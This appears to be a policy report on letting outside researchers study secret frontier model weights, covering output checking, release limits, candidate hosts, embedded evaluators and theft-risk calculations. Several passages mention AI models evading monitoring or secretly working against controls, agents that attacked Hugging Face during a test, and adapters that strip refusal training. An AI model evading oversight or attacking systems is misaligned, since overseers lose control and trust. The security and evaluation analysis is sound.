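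In a data enclave, a researcher selects the results to take out and explains what they are. A trained checker who didn't work on the project then examines them, and some facilities require two checkers. The checker might refuse a table showing that two people in a village have a certain disease, since their neighbours could guess who they are. A common rule of thumb is that every number in a table must describe at least ten people.

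Checkers also have to consider what the facility has already released. A table for a whole village and another that leaves out one street may each be harmless alone, but anyone with both can subtract one from the other and learn about the people on that street.

Some facilities apply their rules strictly, which is quick and predictable but blocks some harmless results. Others treat the rules as a starting point and allow exceptions if the researcher can explain why a result is safe. They also sort results by type. The coefficients of a statistical model fitted to data on thousands of people rarely reveal anything about one person, so checkers can pass them quickly and spend their time on detailed tables.

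The British project SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) built software for the routine part of this work. Researchers produce tables and statistical models with commands much like their usual ones. The software checks each result against the facility's rules and flags any that break them. Researchers can then fix the problem or request an exception, and a human checker makes the final decision.

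GRAIMATTER, another British project, produced guidance in 2022 on an output that is harder to check: machine-learning models that researchers have trained on confidential records. A trained model can retain details about individuals, and some types store actual records from the training data. Nobody can find these by reading through the numbers that make up the model. The project's recommendations include planning for the release from the start, training with software that prevents known mistakes, and attacking the finished model to see what it reveals before releasing it.

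Those enclaves protect the data that researchers use to make models. GRAIMATTER's approach also fits a frontier-model facility, where the model itself is secret. Before releasing a new type of output, the host's security staff can try to recover protected information from it, using everything the facility has already released.

The rule of ten people has no established equivalent for weights, but the host can work out a rough one. A thief would need activations from about 10,000 tokens to solve for the weights of a simple layer with 10,000 inputs, so 100 tokens would provide at most 1 per cent of the activations needed. The host could limit releases to 100 tokens per layer, counted across all teams because two teams might share what they have. A thief who already knows something about the weights may need fewer than 10,000 tokens, so the host should test the limit before relying on it.

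### A release table for model research

The rules below adapt data enclave practices to the outputs of a model facility. They are a proposal rather than established practice, and the sizes are only examples.

| Output | Size | Main risk | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 KB per 1,000 words | Hidden data, dangerous instructions, or material for distillation | Verify it by running the model again, and have a checker read a sample. Release only short excerpts from helpful-only versions |
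| Scores | Less than 1 KB | Little, if the numbers are few and rounded | Release automatically after software checks the format |
| Plots | 100 KB | The file may include the data behind the picture | Release a plain image that the host's software has drawn |
| Probes | 20 KB per layer | The numbers may come directly from the weights | Release only probes that the host's own tool has trained, up to a fixed number per layer |
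| Activations | 2 MB per token for all layers | Someone could use them to work out the weights | Keep in the enclave, with rare exceptions for small samples |
| Fine-tuned weights | 1 TB, or 10 to 200 MB for an adapter | A full set is a working copy of the model, and an adapter can remove safeguards | Never release a full set. Release an adapter only if the developer agrees |

Scores should go through without a human checker, because most experiments end in a few numbers and waiting for someone to review them would delay everyone. The software should round each score to the precision that the experiment supports.

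Human checkers can't read all the text. A limit of 1 GB a day allows about 170 million words, and someone reading 250 words a minute for seven hours gets through about 105,000, so the host would need about 1,600 readers. Most of the text can stay in the facility's outer network, where the team's own programs analyse it, and checkers need to read only what researchers want to take away.

Because researchers can photograph a laptop's screen, the host shouldn't display any output there that it considers too dangerous to release. A photograph of a few ordinary answers does little harm, but a photograph of a single page could capture instructions for making a chemical weapon. Researchers who have to read such material should do so in a secured room.

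Adapters are the hardest case. An adapter does nothing without the original weights, but its dimensions reveal something about the model's architecture, and if the weights ever leak, an adapter that removes the refusal training will work on the stolen copy. The legal-documents team is studying how often the model refuses, so it doesn't need to export its adapter. It can export the refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, the settings and a few example answers. Other researchers who want to check the result could apply to use the adapter inside the facility, provided the host archives it instead of deleting it with the rest of the project.

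The developer has a legitimate interest in release decisions because its secrets are at stake, but it may also want to suppress an embarrassing result. The host should therefore list the permitted reasons for refusing a release, such as exposing weights or dangerous instructions, and exclude damage to the developer's reputation. A developer that objects should have to name one of those reasons by a deadline, and someone independent of both sides should settle the dispute.

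The postdoc's request is simple under these rules. The host's tool trained her probe, her team is well below the limit for that layer, and the file is 20 KB. The software releases the accuracy score at once. A checker confirms that the probe matches the record of the run, adds it to the running total for that layer, and sends it to her.

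## Choosing who hosts the weights

The postdoc got her probe because a checker released it. Who employs that checker would matter much more if she had found evidence that the model misleads its users. The host approves experiments, runs the code and decides what leaves the facility. The agency funding the 20 performers therefore needs a host that it trusts with those decisions and that the developer trusts with the weights.

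The developer could host the research itself. Alternatively, a government laboratory could take a copy of the weights, or an independent facility that many institutions share, such as a national computing centre, could do so.

| | Developer | Government laboratory | Independent or shared facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sites holding the weights | None | One | One, or more if the facility has several sites |
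| Independence from the developer | Weak | Strong, but the laboratory answers to the government of the day | Strong if the developer doesn't fund it |
| Security expertise | Knows the model and its software; between SL2 and SL3 by Thiergart's 2025 estimate | Long experience of guarding secrets, little of running frontier models for outsiders | Good at defence research centres, probably weaker at university computing centres |
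| Cost | Lowest, because the buildings and staff already exist | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for a new facility | Similar for a new facility, less in an existing secure building |
| Legal authority over the model | Full, as its owner | In the United States, mostly what the developer agrees to | What the developer agrees to |

A developer that sets up separate research machines makes another copy of the weights, but that copy stays inside an organisation that already guards one. Using either of the other hosts gives thieves a second organisation to target and leaves the developer's own copy as exposed as before.

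### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The closest arrangement to developer hosting so far is the embedded evaluator, who works for another organisation but sits in the developer's office and uses its internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators with roughly the access its own employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic had already set a small precedent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that the company had recently given employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose post on limiting outgoing data came up earlier.

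Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started receiving this access. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders who then publish their conclusions.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture would be a problem for interpretability researchers, since activations can reveal parts of it. The postdoc could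 work around this with the host's own probe-training tool, but a team that wanted to browse the model's internals probably couldn't.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest, where the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish.

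OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), depending on the assessment. Goodfire's work is the closest to the postdoc's because its researchers study the model's internals during training runs, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

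Apollo is investigating whether models secretly work against the controls on them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has selected.

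The commentator thezvi praised the choice of organisations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The criticism seems fair, since the evaluators have a written agreement on which questions they may ask, and few employees need one. Under the interview rules quoted in the post, Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

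These terms are useful to an agency negotiating for its performers because two developers have already agreed not to suppress findings just because they are unfavorable, and to let reviewers complain publicly about redactions. The developers did not concede either point easily, since Reuters reported in the same week as Anthropic's announcement that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

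The programme would be much larger, though. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. The programme's 100 researchers, working full time for three years, would need 3,600, which is 150 times as much. A developer can find desks for six visitors and watch them closely, but it would have to give 100 researchers a remote facility with the controls described in the earlier sections, and neither company has announced one. The work is also different, because embedded evaluators check a company's claims about its own safety, whereas performers bring questions that the company may not care about.

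Some questions can only be studied at the developer's own site. In its June review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that if a later model misbehaved less, it might be safer or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR argued that researchers can't tell which is true from a traditional pre-release test and need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A second site with a copy of the finished weights wouldn't help much, because the relevant evidence is in the training records and the logs of how staff used the model.

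CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six technology companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. An auditor's contract will not by itself give researchers access to the model, but the company will have to build some of what that access requires, such as accounts for outsiders and rules on what they may publish.

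### The European Union's access commitments

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused.

Signatories to the code commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators for models that could pose the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search in good faith and find nobody suitable. The evaluators should get enough time (the code suggests at least 20 business days) and enough access, which may include the model's internals and versions with fewer safeguards. The code doesn't specify where the evaluators should work. It also doesn't require a developer to release the weights or to support research unrelated to assessing the model's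 risks.

The AI Act goes further than the code. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and to request access through an API or other technical means, including to the source code. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models were due to start in August 2026. The Act gives the Commission the clearest legal authority over access of any possible host or sponsor, but that authority exists for checking compliance, so a university group could not invoke it to study how a model represents truth.

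Since the code appeared, evaluators have often had fewer than 20 business days to test a model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that the UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before launch. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. Neither case proves a breach, because the code has exceptions and other evaluators may have had longer.

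The embedded pilots are longer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour after training. OpenAI's announcement links the pilots to the White House Accord, so the code may not have prompted them. A year-long experiment still needs a separate agreement.

### What government testers receive

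The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Department of Commerce, tests models for the government. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after public release, but did not require the results to be public and did not include every frontier developer.

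A tester can have access to a model without holding its weights. The published terms don't specify where the weights stay, but they probably stayed with the developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal to expand the centre, warned that the centre would need a sufficiently secure cluster to host a model's internals without an unacceptable risk of theft. The proposal treats that cluster as not yet built.

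The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation. In 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the developers released them. The location of the weights during those tests is also not public. In the institute's trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, described earlier, GPT-2 stood in for the secret model on a rented Microsoft machine. That suggests the institute had no routine way to run a developer's weights with a neutral host.

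President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order mostly concerns cybersecurity, but part of it bears on hosting and formalises some of this.

1. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
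2. Developers may volunteer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government has to meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
3. The government and the developer together select the trusted partners, who get early access in order to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

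The order rules out using this process as a basis for compulsory licensing. It doesn't mention the weights, so a developer could satisfy it with an ordinary online connection. The details should be in the voluntary framework, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August without releasing it.

The performers can't count on becoming trusted partners. The order is aimed at critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals that need to repair their software before hackers get the same model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that trusted-partner status has no public criteria and recommends that the government publish some. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside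 to catch errors. Thirty days is also too short for most research. The legal-documents team might spend that long preparing its data.

### Political independence

A government host doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill for its budget, but it faces other pressures. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same Associated Press story, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

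This is a poor sign for performers who need to publish. A host that doesn't publish its own findings might still let performers publish theirs, but the agency should get that commitment in writing. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, similarly objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and that researchers outside the process can't find out how the government sets its threshold. Keeping secret which attacks the government can detect is reasonable, but secrecy is much harder to justify for an experiment on whether fine-tuning weakens refusals.

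A government that hosts a model may also be taking action against its developer. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer might reasonably ask whether the government would use researchers' findings at its laboratory as evidence for another such decision. The hosting agreement would have to specify who else in government can see the results.

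### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory in New Mexico, has gone further than testing. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share Venado, and the plan was to run it on a classified network.

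A leading developer was willing to put the weights of a secret model at Los Alamos, in a building it did not own. Los Alamos is an unusually reassuring host because it has armed guards, cleared staff and decades of practice at keeping nuclear secrets. A civilian laboratory would find it harder to win the same agreement. The announcement left out most of what another host would want to know, such as who holds the decryption key, whether the laboratory's administrators can read the weights, and what happens to the file when a newer model replaces it.

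Scientists at Los Alamos use the model as a tool for their own work. They have not said that they study its internals or retrain it for outsiders, and university researchers without clearances can't log in to a classified network. Los Alamos is therefore a good precedent for keeping a second copy, but it offers little guidance on running experiments for 20 performers.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Where the weights are |
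|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release | Not public, probably with the developer |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests before release | Early versions, sometimes only days before launch | Not public, probably with the developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Not public, since the framework is unpublished |
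| OpenAI's model on Venado | Use of the model by three weapons laboratories | On the supercomputer at Los Alamos |
| METR at Anthropic | Access to internal systems from company computers | With the developer |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Checkpoints, code and data for agreed assessments | With the developer |

### Proposals for a secure government facility

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a much larger version of CAISI, called CAISI+. CAISI+ would do its most sensitive work in a core SL5 facility with no outside network connection, and run less sensitive tests at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The memo uses an earlier estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models needs only 128 to 512 advanced GPUs, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

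That is enough for some of the programme, but perhaps not all. A model of one terabyte needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, though newer chips hold more. The smaller cluster could load nine copies at once and the larger one 39, before allowing for working memory. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes several times as much memory as running it, so only two or three teams could do that at a time in the smaller cluster. CAISI+ would also have its own tests to run, and the memo doesn't reserve any capacity for universities.

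The memo estimates that setup would cost $155–275 million and operation $67–155 million a year, for a five-year total of $490 million to $1.05 billion. The facility that holds the weights would account for only part of this cost, because most of the staff would do research, test models and advise the government. CAISI's budget in mid-2025 was $10 million a year.

The plan was to start building the SL5 facility after 12 to 18 months and reach full capacity by early 2027. That date now looks out of reach. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was still asking Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. As an interim step, the memo suggests using classified computers at the Energy Department's laboratories, but this would exclude most academic researchers because they lack clearances. The memo includes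 no alternative if nobody builds the secure cluster in time, and acknowledges that the centre could not then host a model's internals safely.

In the same August report, the Institute for Progress called on defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and RAND to agree guidelines for protecting weights and to test them in a government cluster at SL4 or SL5. If a company found that it had trained a model too dangerous to keep behind its own defences, it could move the weights there. AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers could donate the hardware. The report cites RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a commercial-scale version.

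The lower figure, though attractive next to CAISI+, is for RAND's kind of data centre, which only runs finished models and so would suit only the hacking team. The other two teams do the kind of research that is hardest to do through an ordinary API. An agency comparing prices should first check whether the facility will run researchers' own code.

An earlier Institute for Progress essay on a national sprint towards SL5 proposes that the government start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, then move to full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these facilities, and private partners would help run them. Only vetted people needed to operate a facility could enter it, which suits remote research better than a reading room. The essay also explains why companies may underinvest in security: they bear only a fraction of the harm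 from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't falls behind them. This is a good argument for public money, but it doesn't settle whether a public facility should be open to outside researchers, which the essay doesn't propose.

### National research computing

The United States already has a programme for sharing computers with researchers who can't afford their own. It grew out of worry that universities were falling behind companies. In 2021 a blueprint from Stanford University proposed a "national research cloud" that would give academics computing power and government data. A federal task force then designed the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) and in January 2023 asked for $2.6 billion over six years for it.

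In 2022, researchers at GovAI, a British organisation that studies the governance of AI, advised the NAIRR task force that computing time alone would not let academics study the most capable models, because training one cost far more than any researcher's share. They suggested that NAIRR also provide trained models through structured access, meaning that researchers would use a model through a controlled interface without downloading it. This is essentially hosted access, and NAIRR would have been the natural place to offer it.

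The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with other federal agencies and companies, which contributed computing time, software and credits. The pilot has supported several hundred projects. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for an operations centre to take NAIRR beyond the pilot, while bills to establish it permanently in law were before Congress. Researchers can use open models on NAIRR's machines, and some companies have offered credits for their APIs. But the pilot allocates resources that belong to many organisations, and it has no single enclave that holds a developer's secret weights.

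The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the pilot set up for research on sensitive data, such as patients' medical records. It is meant to keep that data private while researchers train or run models on it. Despite its name, it was not designed to keep a frontier model's weights from a foreign intelligence service.

Most of the controls needed to protect model weights differ from those needed to protect medical records. People who check medical results have no reason to ask whether a released table of numbers would help someone reconstruct a layer of a model. A facility for records also may not need an egress limit low enough to stop a terabyte from leaving within a year. NAIRR Secure's operators have experience vetting users, handling agreements and reviewing results, so a new host would benefit from hiring some of them. But a host that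 offered NAIRR Secure as it stands would still have to build the weight enclave.

### Research centres between government and industry

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a compromise between a government laboratory and a private institute. A university, non-profit or company runs it under a long contract with a federal agency, and the contract restricts what other work the center may take on. Los Alamos and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory are both FFRDCs. The second and third columns of the table of hosts are therefore less distinct than they look.

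The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 article recommends using such centres to check the government's assessments under Executive Order 14409. Limits on outside work keep the centres from depending on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The centres named in the article already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Department of Defense, which limits the extra cost. The federal agencies would still make the final decision.

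These advantages apply equally to hosting, although the article doesn't propose it. An existing centre could start sooner than a new agency, and its staff are used to protecting other people's secrets. The main doubt is whether the centre could run a frontier model well. Loading a terabyte of weights across dozens of accelerators and letting researchers change activations mid-run requires engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. The developer might have to lend engineers, who would then need accounts on the host's machines.

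The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* instead proposes that the Department of Commerce sponsor a new FFRDC to advance the science of AI and identify its security risks. The new laboratory could host outside researchers as part of its core mission, whereas a defence centre would fit them in around other work. But it would take years to set up, and the department's existing AI centre has trouble staying independent of the White House.

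An independent host would be most valuable to a programme that compares models from several developers. Rival companies are unlikely to store weights on each other's machines, so if developers hosted the models, research teams would have to learn a different system at each company, with different rules on what they may take out. A neutral host could offer every model through one interface. But it would also hold the secrets of several companies, which would make it a more tempting target than any single developer and might lead the most cautious developer to stay away.

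### A host for the 20 performers

For a programme that starts in 2027, the developer's own site is probably the only realistic place for the weights. The government facilities are still proposals, Los Alamos is closed to most academics, and NAIRR has no enclave. The agency also has no obvious way under American law to require a developer to hand over a copy. The CAISI+ memo suggests studying whether existing emergency powers, such as the Defense Production Act, could be used to get access to models, which implies that nobody should rely on those powers yet.

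The agency can still keep the developer from controlling the research by dividing the host's work. The developer would keep the weights on a separate set of machines that it maintains. An independent body, perhaps one of the existing FFRDCs, would approve experiments, employ the output checkers and settle disputes. This takes the most sensitive judgements away from the company with an interest in them. It also requires no new site and costs far less than building one, since the independent body mainly needs staff.

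A developer that owns the machines can still interfere in less obvious ways. It could give the programme low priority when computing is scarce, retire the model halfway through a study, or substitute a version that behaves better. Confidential computing offers some protection against substitution. The independent body records a hash of the weights file at the start, and each run's attestation must show that the program loaded a file with the same hash. But the developer could prepare a well-behaved version before the hash is recorded, so somebody should also compare the model's answers with those of the version customers use.

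The contract has to deal with the rest. Terms worth insisting on include:

- a fixed version of the model for the length of each project, and a minimum share of computing time
- a closed list of reasons for withholding information or redacting results, as OpenAI accepted in part with Apollo
- the right to publish the fact of a refusal, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both conceded to evaluators
- performers chosen by the agency, with the developer able to object only on stated security grounds.

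The last of these will probably be the hardest to obtain. Both companies picked their own embedded evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

The developer will have demands too. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing, including isolation, the handling of login details, requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and the conditions for stopping a test. Such a review would tighten the rules on requests like the hacking team's for a helpful-only version with the filters off. The team's request will be easier to grant if its simulated targets run in the facility's outer network, where the developer can verify that nothing reaches the internet.

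A government laboratory is the better choice when the research needs secrets that the government won't share with a company. The CAISI+ memo gives the example of testing whether a model could help design nuclear weapons. Because the test questions themselves are sensitive, it makes more sense to move the weights to the laboratory, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. If two or three of the 20 performers do this kind of work, they can use a cleared laboratory while the others stay on the developer's machines.

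The agency should also keep the option of moving the teams to another host later. If the teams write their experiments for an open-source interface such as NNsight, and the independent body keeps the approvals, logs and release records, a national facility that opens in 2029 could take over the programme without making all 20 teams start again. The facility would need only the weights from the developer, which by then would have two years of records showing how the teams had behaved.

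## Estimating how much leakage risk is removed

If the agency and the developer disagree about how dangerous a hosted programme is, a simple probability model can help them find out why. It estimates how likely theft of the weights is under each arrangement and how much that estimate changes with the assumptions. Too few leaks are known to estimate a rate, so the figures below are assumptions that a real programme should replace with its own.

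### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose each organisation that holds the weights has a chance *p* of losing them to a thief in a given year. Its chance of keeping them safe is 1 − *p*. If there are *n* holders, and a theft from one doesn't make a theft from another more or less likely, the chance that all of them keep the weights safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

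1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A thief needs only one copy, so "at least one" is the right thing to measure.

We assume that *p* is 2 per cent for every holder and that each of the 20 performers adds 0.05 per cent if it connects remotely instead of holding a copy. With five researchers at each performer, that is 0.01 per cent per researcher.

If the developer and all 20 performers have copies, there are 21 holders. The chance that none of them loses the weights is 0.98²¹, or about 65 per cent, which leaves a 35 per cent chance of at least one theft. Adding 21 chances of 2 per cent would give 42 per cent, which is too high because it counts a year with two thefts twice.

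| Arrangement | Calculation for one year | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer plus 20 copies | 1 − 0.98²¹ | 35% | 72% |
| Developer plus a government-hosted copy | 1 − 0.98² × 0.9995²⁰ | 5% | 14% |
| Remote access at the developer | 1 − 0.98 × 0.9995²⁰ | 3% | 9% |
| Developer alone | 1 − 0.98 | 2% | 6% |

On these figures, remote access through the developer lowers the yearly risk of a leak by about 32 percentage points compared with handing out copies of the weights, and remote access to a government-hosted copy lowers it by about 30. Who hosts the model therefore affects this risk much less than whether the weights are distributed.

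But a developer that currently offers only an ordinary API would compare hosting with the last row, where the yearly risk is 2 per cent. For that developer, hosting raises the risk to 3 or 5 per cent. The agency and the developer can therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether hosting makes the weights safer.

### Testing the assumptions

The table below changes the assumptions one or two at a time. "Host" means the government laboratory in the third column and the developer in the fourth.

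| Change | Developer plus 20 copies | Government-hosted copy | Remote access at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 5% | 3% |
| The host's theft rate is ten times higher (20%) | 35% | 22% | 21% |
| Each remote performer adds ten times as much risk (0.5%) | 35% | 13% | 11% |
| Both of the above | 35% | 29% | 28% |
| Half of each holder's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 20% | 4% | 3% |
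| All of it comes from a shared flaw | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The second row represents a facility that attracts stronger attackers than the performers would. Hosting still has a lower leakage risk, but its advantage shrinks by more than half.

The third row matters most to the developer. If each remote performer adds 0.5 per cent, remote performers account for most of the risk of hosting at the developer's site, so there would be good reason to spend more on controls on accounts, code and outputs than on the building. Remote access would be as risky as handing out copies only if each remote performer added 2 per cent, the same as a performer with its own copy. That could happen if the boundary around the weights didn't work at all.

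The formula also assumes that holders fail independently, which isn't quite true if they all run the same software. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through the software supply chain, such as planting malicious code in an open-source AI library, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. One compromised library could expose all 21 holders at once. If that danger is already part of each holder's 2 per cent, the chance of at least one theft falls, because the thefts tend to happen together. With half of each holder's risk shared, the chance with 20 copies is 20 per cent instead of 35. If the danger comes on top of the 2 per cent, a 3 per cent chance of a shared flaw adds between two and three percentage points to the risk of every arrangement.

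The last row assumes that all 21 holders always fail together, which is unrealistic. A dishonest employee at one university doesn't make employees elsewhere dishonest, and the Mistral leak came from a single customer's employee. Under this assumption, copies are slightly safer than hosting, because 21 holders are no riskier than one and hosting adds the risk from remote performers.

The 2 per cent figure may be far too low for a determined state. The Institute for Progress says well-resourced state-backed attackers can already steal weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. If every holder had a 20 per cent chance of losing the weights, the chance of a theft would be 99 per cent with 20 copies, 37 per cent with a government-hosted copy and 21 per cent with remote access at the developer. Hosting would avoid most of the extra risk of sharing the model, but it wouldn't reduce the developer's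 own 20 per cent risk.

### When the advantage disappears

A government facility would be no safer than 20 copies if its own theft rate reached about 33 per cent a year. To find this figure, set the risks of the two arrangements equal. The developer holds a copy in both, so its own risk cancels out, and the break-even rate is:

1 − ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *u*))²⁰

Each performer has a theft rate of *p* if it holds a copy and adds a risk of *u* if it connects remotely. If *p* is 2 per cent and *u* is 0.05 per cent, the facility's theft rate would have to reach 32.6 per cent, about 16 times the assumed rate, to cancel the reduction in risk. If the developer is the host, its theft rate would have to rise from 2 per cent to about 34 per cent.

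The break-even rate depends heavily on how careful the performers are.

| Theft rate at each performer | Developer plus 20 copies | Break-even rate for a government facility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% | 9% |
| 1% | 20% | 17% |
| 2% | 35% | 33% |
| 5% | 65% | 64% |

If the performers are defence research centres with cleared staff, a theft rate of 0.5 per cent each might be reasonable, and a facility with a 10 per cent theft rate would be worse than giving them copies. For ordinary university groups, 5 per cent seems more plausible than 0.5 per cent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

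One careless performer can also nearly double the overall risk of theft. If 19 performers cut their theft rates to 0.5 per cent but the twentieth stays at 10 per cent, the chance of at least one theft is 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if all 20 had reached 0.5 per cent.

The break-even rate also depends on the number of performers. With five performers at 2 per cent each, it is about 9 per cent. With one, it is just under 2 per cent, because a government-hosted copy replaces the performer's copy. A facility built for one or two teams therefore needs some other justification, such as much better security than the teams could provide.

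### Research techniques that people can remember

The risk model covers only theft of the weights. Hosting does less to protect algorithmic insights, such as knowledge of how to design and train better or cheaper models, improve them after their main training, or run them more efficiently.

Algorithmic insights are valuable because they can improve many future models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit from a stolen training method, but can then use it on every later model, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that the thief can use immediately.

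Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025 and consulted 20 experts in total. They list 44 ways to steal insights, including six that apply only to insights, such as drawing information out of people in conversation. Their participants considered human sources the greatest threat. Staff may accidentally reveal a technique in a conference talk or over a drink, and some of the most important ideas are short enough for someone to overhear in a phone call.

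Techniques can also leak through code, which researchers may keep on laptops or paste into shared documents. The postdoc has no access to the developer's training code, but an engineer helping with her experiment might send her a few lines of it to explain an error. An AI coding assistant could also show her some if the host let it search every project's files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as an emerging risk at AI companies. The assistant in a shared facility should therefore be able to read files only from the project it is helping with.

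Screens are a problem for a similar reason. A stranger in a café can read a diagram of the model over a researcher's shoulder.

Model weights reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so hosting helps by not giving outside researchers copies to study at leisure. But 100 researchers can still tell others what they learn. To protect its insights, the host has to limit what each researcher learns.

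Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing sensitive knowledge into compartments so that each person learns only part of it. At their third security level, each compartment has a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so a single insider shouldn't be able to collect everything. The postdoc's compartment might contain the names of her approved layers and the size of their outputs, but nothing about how the developer trained them. This will sometimes frustrate researchers, because a result they can't explain may depend on information in another compartment.

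### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't require access to the weights either. AI companies routinely distill their own models, for example to make a cheaper version. The dispute is about doing it secretly with a competitor's model.

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI alleged abuse of its API rather than a break-in, and that it said only that DeepSeek "may have" used large numbers of automated queries. The accusations in 2026 were more detailed.

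| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, April to June |
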